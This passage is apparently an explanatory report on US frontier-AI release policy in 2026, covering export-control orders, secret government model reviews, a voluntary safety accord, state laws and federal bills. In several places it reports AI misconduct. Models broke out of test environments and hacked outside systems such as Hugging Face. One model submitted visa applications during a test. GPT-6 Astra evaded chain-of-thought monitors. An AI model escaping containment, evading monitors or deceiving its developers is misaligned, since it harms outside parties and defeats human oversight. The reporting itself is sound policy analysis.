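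Section 1758, however, applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving other departments and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. The department's 2018 request for comments on AI came more than seven years before these models existed.

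The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets the bureau require a licence for any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The two provisions partly make up for each other's limits. Section 1758 could support a worldwide rule, but only for an identified technology. The military-intelligence rule needs no such identification, but it covers only particular countries. Both require an export or transfer of something the regulations control, so neither is enough if a customer using Fable 5 over the internet receives nothing that is controlled.

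### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law treats information as technology only if it is necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

Model weights fit the definition better. Biden's Diffusion Rule had treated them as controllable, and Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export law. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have covered the foreign employees who work with them but would not have stopped the public service.

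Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on what the model writes. The regulations already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user the information needed to develop such a tool, that answer may itself count as technology under the regulations, and the user has received it. This argument is persuasive for an answer containing a working attack, but it does not apply to a translated letter or a corrected spreadsheet. The government would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from ordinary ones, which the two sides disputed.

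Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that he named the two models but did not mention particular kinds of answer. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software because so many people used Fable. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic sells access to the model but has never published it.

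### Whether using a model is an export

In three advisory opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken a narrow view of what counts as an export in cloud computing. The opinions covered rented computing capacity (2009), foreign employees who maintain a cloud company's systems (2011) and software that customers use online (2014). According to Mayer Brown, the bureau's consistent position was that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. Companies had relied for years on the opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

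Other rules support the same conclusion. A deemed export requires a release, and the bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. A foreign employee in the United States can therefore receive a complete program in that form without a licence. It would be odd to require a licence for a foreign customer who receives only the program's answers.

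The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output, because a rival can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering, in which a skilled person laboriously recovers source code from object code, and notes that this possibility has never made object code subject to the deemed-export rule. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since American agencies say Chinese companies have actually distilled US models on a very large scale. That supports requiring a licence when a rival developer collects millions of answers, but it is hardly a reason to treat answering one question from a Canadian lawyer as an export of Fable 5.

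The department's conduct also counts against its theory, because officials had treated Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close that gap by giving the bureau authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought the bureau lacked this authority. A bill passed by one chamber is not strong evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. But the Senate had not passed the bill by June, and in December Congress was still considering a licence requirement for remote access to chips.

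In the government's favour, advisory opinions are not laws, and the bureau can change its interpretation. Its earlier opinions concerned ordinary software and rented computers, which could not plan an attack for their users. A court might accept that a service that can write a working attack on request needs different treatment. It would probably be less sympathetic to the government telling a company about the new interpretation on a Friday evening and giving it 90 minutes to comply under threat of criminal penalties.

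### From certain countries to the whole world

The strongest part of the government's case is the claim that a foreign military might want these models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that claim a factual basis. Military-intelligence agencies could get access through accounts in friendly countries, as Chinese AI companies do using proxies and false identities. A ban limited to users with Chinese or Russian addresses would therefore have been easy to evade.

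This supports some controls outside the listed countries, such as identity checks or licences for suspicious customers. But it is a poor justification for requiring a licence for every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had hired and vetted. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to reach every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Section 1758 could in principle provide that authority, but the department would then have to answer the House members' question about the identification process.

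The government had other options, but they also had problems. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions, covers services more broadly, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route, in which the bureau would publish technical criteria in the temporary control category it used for satellite-imagery software in 2020. Every developer would then know which models the rule covered, but the rule would still have to address remote access.

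The government's best case is that it had a plausible basis for controlling Fable's weights and perhaps its most dangerous answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, whereas *Harvard Law Review* called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Under either view, the order may still have gone too far by covering all use by all foreigners.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

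On 23 June, before access was restored, an Anthropic customer sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a US start-up that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases. It employed developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5.

Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law, and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also claimed that Fable's answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers law exempts. That claim had a weakness, because Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act. The Act also excludes most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review statute, so Legion would have had to show that the department had acted outside its powers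 or violated the Constitution.

The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had negotiated rather than challenge the order in court, although its statement on the day of the shutdown had called for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

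The department therefore kept its claim to the power without having to defend it before a judge. At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward under the voluntary executive order. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

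## July to December 2026: government review under unpublished rules

OpenAI had been discussing the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic shut off Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House had also seen a preview of the model's capabilities. In late June, on the eve of the launch, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start by giving GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

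Axios's source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

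With GPT-5.6, officials asked for more than Executive Order 14409 describes. The order provides for government access before a model goes to selected partners and leaves the public release date to the company. Officials asked OpenAI to postpone the public release, five weeks before the order's voluntary framework was due. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank's blog post published on the day of the preview, argued that the order had actually created an involuntary preapproval system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to show that officials meant to treat the whole industry this way and had not singled out Anthropic.

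### Who chose the first users

OpenAI said in its launch statement that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as entities that the government had vetted. If OpenAI only informed the government, the company still chose the partners itself.

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrangement as part of a programme called Gold Eagle. Under it, Anthropic needed government approval for its list of Project Glasswing partners, and OpenAI needed the same for Daybreak, its similar programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

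Both accounts could be true. A company may be free to stay out of the process but have little say over the list of partners once it joins. CNBC's sources were anonymous, but their account fits what officials had done openly. The White House had asked Anthropic in the spring not to add more users of Mythos Preview, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list of the partners who could use Mythos 5 again. "Dictating" is too strong a word if officials approved nearly every list unchanged, but it would help to know how often they removed a name that a company had proposed or added one of their own.

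### The August framework

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials discussed the framework at the White House with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

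The order classifies the hacking tests and the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, but it does not classify the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework private. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

| Matter | What the public knows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | The NSA leads their design | Classified |
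| Score that makes a model "covered" | Nothing | Classified; officials may tell developers |
| Text of the framework | Partial accounts from unnamed sources | Unclassified, unpublished |
| Trusted partners | No official criteria | Unpublished |
| Sharing a model with allied governments | Nothing | Unknown |
| What follows if officials find a serious danger | The order gives them no power to delay a release | Framework's terms unknown |

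According to Nolan's sources, a company agrees to give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. They said officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in a high-security environment that logs every use. Nolan does not mention any duty to fix problems the reviewers find or to wait for their approval.

A covered model is reportedly one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities, and presents a national security risk. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined the last two criteria. If the reports are right, officials could ask to see a model because of the information it can provide about pathogens, although the order's test covers only hacking.

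Asking for a nearly finished model lets reviewers examine the version that customers will use, including safeguards that an early version may not have. But the company has less time to fix anything they find, and less of its own testing left to do during the review. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in early November was about two months behind the closed models, so a full 30-day wait could use up nearly half of an American company's lead.

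Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which doesn't make clear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff. That would be a significant concession, because companies use new models internally long before they sell them, and OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. But the order calls for protections against insider threats while the government has a model, so the limit may apply to the government's reviewers.

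Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, though some told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. The omission also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. One practical reason for it is that Chinese companies would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA. But a US company that planned to publish a dangerous model's weights would also escape review, even though that release, unlike a closed model's, could not be reversed.

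### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the White House meeting. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking, the most serious level in the company's risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level that has the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

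OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it realised that Astra might reach this level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Organisations in the Daybreak programme received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking features to a small group of trusted testers.

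For everyone else, OpenAI relied on safeguards. It had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 did, and to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It also monitored the model for harmful actions that no user had asked for. The monitors worked partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

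The government's role is unclear. Axios's report of the launch describes the delay as the company's decision, and neither that report nor OpenAI's overview mentions a federal review. If CNBC's sources were right about Daybreak in July, officials may have approved the organisations that received Astra first. There would also have been time for a full review, since the launch came 30 days after the meeting of 4 August. Because the government does not say which models it has reviewed, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed Astra.

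Astra's release is hard to reconcile with a consistent government standard. In June officials held back GPT-5.6 because it resembled Mythos. Ten weeks later OpenAI made Astra, a considerably more capable model, generally available, apparently without public objection from officials. Astra may have had better safeguards, or officials may have completed a review before the launch. They may also have become less worried about this level of ability once more companies had reached it.

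The evidence for better safeguards comes from OpenAI, as does the Critical rating, although outside testers as well as the company's own staff looked for jailbreaks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a commercial interest in presenting Astra as safe, but it disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor, which makes its account more credible.

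### The Super Intelligence Force and its auditors

By the autumn the White House was also worried about how models behaved before release. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems during tests, which a rule about release would not have prevented. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on how the companies should control their own models. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

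*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's terms. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess the same controls. The internal team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord adds no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that the government might one day write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

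On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to carry this work forward. Its name follows another order he signed on the day of the accord, directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

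The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, and Michael began building a system through which companies would warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

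The task force's leaders had already warned companies, however, that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. They did not say how they would respond to either. According to the State Department, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the warning, which was the task force's first action.

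On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises. The table combines the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) with the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
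| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
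| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it finds a breach |

A company can therefore meet the end-of-year deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit has been completed. The agreement also does not make a new model's release depend on an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

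The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which outside accountants check a company's books and report to a committee of its board. But accountants work to published standards, and the law punishes a company that files false accounts. AI auditors don't yet have either kind of support, though they may get some of it from industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes safety standards for its own members.

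### What happens to a company that declines

A developer that released a model like Astra without telling the government would break no rule in Executive Order 14409. The order has no penalties and disclaims any licence requirement. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop officials who tried to impose one without a plausible basis in statute. The United States therefore does not license frontier models in the usual sense, because a company can lawfully release one without permission.

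After the launch, the Commerce Department could send the developer an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the developer might have to shut the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. It could go to court, but the 2018 Act limits judicial review, and the only known suit over the June letter ended without a ruling. Just Security's confidence in the courts is reasonable for a formal permit system, but less reassuring for a company that loses its customers immediately and may wait months for a hearing.

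A threat like this works only if companies believe it. The Center for American Progress thinks they do, and calls the export order an implicit threat to every later model. Two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI accepted a delay it disliked, which is consistent with that view. But OpenAI had been cooperating before the letter, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. It also sells to the government and had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with it.

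Anthropic's case is an imperfect guide to what happens when a company refuses review, because Anthropic had not refused. US officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The dispute arose over a bypass that Amazon found afterwards, and Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it from an export order. When it settled, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, which is much the same as what companies are asked to volunteer under the August framework. A company that declined might have to make the same promise later, and its product might be unavailable until it did.

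"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it waited for their go-ahead. The label fits Astra less well, since the known facts suggest that OpenAI set its own timetable. Officials seem to have an informal veto that they use when a model alarms them. A licensing agency, by contrast, would normally have to apply a known test to every applicant and explain its rejections.

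### Secrecy, favouritism and the case for informality

Critics from different political camps have objected to this informality. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies can read it.

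Defenders of secrecy can reasonably argue that a published hacking test would soon be useless. That justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not who conducts a review, how long it lasts or what a company may do if it disagrees. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes which models it has tested, under what conditions and how well they did, and its test networks remain useful.

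Outsiders also now have a harder time checking the government's judgment. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the story, adds that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That could speed up decisions, but it also brings the testers closer to the people who decide which companies to favour.

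Favouritism is a risk, but so far it has not been proven. The Center for American Progress warns that outsiders would have no way of detecting it. In its hypothetical examples, the White House gives early access to the Republican National Committee and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee, or approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested and blocks a competitor's. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic's models. However, one federal judge has ruled that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was retaliation, which makes the concern harder to dismiss.

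The advantage for large firms is better documented. The three leading developers commented on the draft framework, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing. These companies can prepare for rules that smaller competitors have never seen. A large company can also afford to leave a finished model unused for 30 days, whereas a start-up with one product may need the revenue. Excluding open-weight models helps some small developers, but not those that sell closed models.

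A regional bank or small security firm that wants early access to a model has no clear remedy if officials turn it down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish access criteria based on what an organisation does. The paper also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The federation admits that this would take some time and money, but the government would still make the final decision and the tests would stay secret.

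The main argument for the present approach is that it is fast. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and cleared it for wide release within about two weeks. The Biden administration took almost a year to propose a permanent reporting rule, which never took effect. Any threshold written into a regulation in June would have been out of date by September, when Astra arrived. A slow review can also do harm. Stratfor warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones.

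But the administration could publish the procedure it already uses, with a time limit and a way to contest the result, and still finish a review in 12 days. The lack of a formal veto also leaves a company with nothing to appeal when officials make a request instead of a decision, even though its supporters count it as a protection for companies.

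## Bills and state laws on releasing frontier models

By December 2026, California and New York had passed laws on releasing frontier models, but Congress had not. The state laws require companies to publish how they handle dangerous models but let the companies decide whether to release a model. Some bills in Congress would give that decision to the government.

### California and New York

California's legislature first tried to regulate releases with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable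 a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

Under California's SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk of releasing a model, and no official would have had to approve the release. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

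State legislators then moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, their risk assessment, and the role of outside testers.

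New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

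| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duty before release | Test the model, add safeguards, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same as SB 53 |
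| State approval | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

If a company found that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen and that its safeguards often failed, SB 1047 would probably have prohibited the release. SB 53 allows the company to publish a summary of the finding and release the model the same day, unless its own framework rules that out. SB 53 therefore makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, which also gives the company a reason to promise less.

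CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. That consensus partly reflects what governors were willing to sign, since the legislatures in both states had first passed stronger bills.

### Test breakouts and the federal bills of summer 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its rules for frontier models were similar to those of California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft was broader in one way, because a safety incident could count as critical even if it harmed nobody. But it left out a case that the state laws include, where a model deceives its developer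 to get around controls.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

The omission of deception looked more serious after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during tests. Other companies later made similar disclosures. Lawmakers had mostly worried about misuse, but these attacks involved no customer and the developers had not intended them, so lawmakers began to worry about loss of control as well.

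Two bills appeared on 23 July, within days of the OpenAI disclosure. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that officials could also restrict a model without shutting it down. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later supported the idea. But a shutdown order would be of little use against an open-weight model.

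The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. A statement in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called that week's breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill now listed deception of a developer as a critical safety incident, along with loss of control and theft of weights. The text is dated 22 July, so the sponsors may have made that change before they heard about the breakout.

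### How the first FRONTIER Act would have worked

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total, a point that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule had left unclear. A developer's duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years:

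| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verifier |

A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, private bodies called independent verification organisations, and companies would not need a licence for each model. A verifier would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fail that test, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

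That gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, and perhaps to list every minor one to protect themselves. They would also find it hard to compare such different benefits and risks. The bill does not specify, for example, how many hours of saved programming work would justify a small increase in the chance of an epidemic.

The bill also contains a version of the marginal risk test that NTIA applied to open weights. A company is not responsible for the risk from information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, but information from other AI models does not count. Under NTIA's approach, a company could defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model, but the bill would rule out that defence, at least for information the model gives its users.

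The bill also covers open-weight models, although they reportedly fall outside the White House's August framework. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had safely sold hosted access to a model for a year could not rely solely on its old assessment if it decided to publish the weights.

One provision would weaken the bill over time by letting the under secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

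Under the bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency. The bill provides for a hearing and court review, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The department promised Anthropic neither when it restricted the company's models in June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

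The July text of the FRONTIER Act did not satisfy everyone worried about models breaking out during tests. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules might prevent escapes, whereas reporting helps other companies learn from escapes that have already happened.

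*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft of a bill that senators were negotiating. The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, overridden state AI laws, and created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, apparently the same one, was still far from a deal.

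### The three leading proposals in December 2026

By early December three other proposals had moved ahead of the Senate draft. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Three House members, including Republican Celeste Maloy, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

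None of the three bills has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with duties that rose with size in the July version | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
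| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What the tests are for | Assessing catastrophic risk, without binding federal safety standards | Deciding whether to approve a model | Checking models against federal safety standards before internal use or release |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | No general licence, but models must meet the standards |
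| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The July FRONTIER Act is the most specific about appeals, providing for a hearing and court review. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act. A right of appeal would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because a refusal or a slow answer would keep a product off the market before it had harmed anyone.

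The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the summer's incidents. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, which is earlier than a rule on release would apply. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders, so a company whose model broke into another firm's network during a test could have to pay for the damage. Jacobs said the bill was needed because companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

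Two of the proposals also deal with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor by itself. The revised FRONTIER Act treats this as a new category of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

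All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the June draft, the July bill and the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden at least some of them. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift. It matters in practice because California is considering much more than disclosure. Hashim and colleagues write that in November a report Newsom commissioned recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. A company might then have to satisfy both the state and federal governments when they disagree about the same model.

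Congress has little time to pass any of the three bills before its current term ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its rules would take effect only 18 months after it passed. By comparison, OpenAI's hacking models went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in about five months.

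### Why supporters want a statute

The executive branch can already delay a release, as it did with GPT-5.6. Bullock argues that Congress should pass a law to replace such improvised powers, which give companies no due process. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, officials would have to publish proposed rules and consider comments before adopting them. Companies could read the rules in advance, and an excluded competitor could compare its treatment with everyone else's.

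A statute also lasts longer than an executive order. Trump ended the reporting duties Biden had imposed in a day because they rested on an executive order, and a later president could revoke Trump's order just as easily. Before a company builds a secure testing facility or a university trains evaluators, it needs some confidence that the rules will still exist in three years.

A new law would not automatically end informal pressure. Unless Congress also limits export controls on hosted models, a company could win approval for a release and still receive a letter like Anthropic's the following week. The choice of regulator matters too. A 2023 Senate framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent body license advanced models. The December proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Published standards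 and court review would make favouritism easier to detect, but the officials making the decisions would still answer to the White House.

### Objections to licensing

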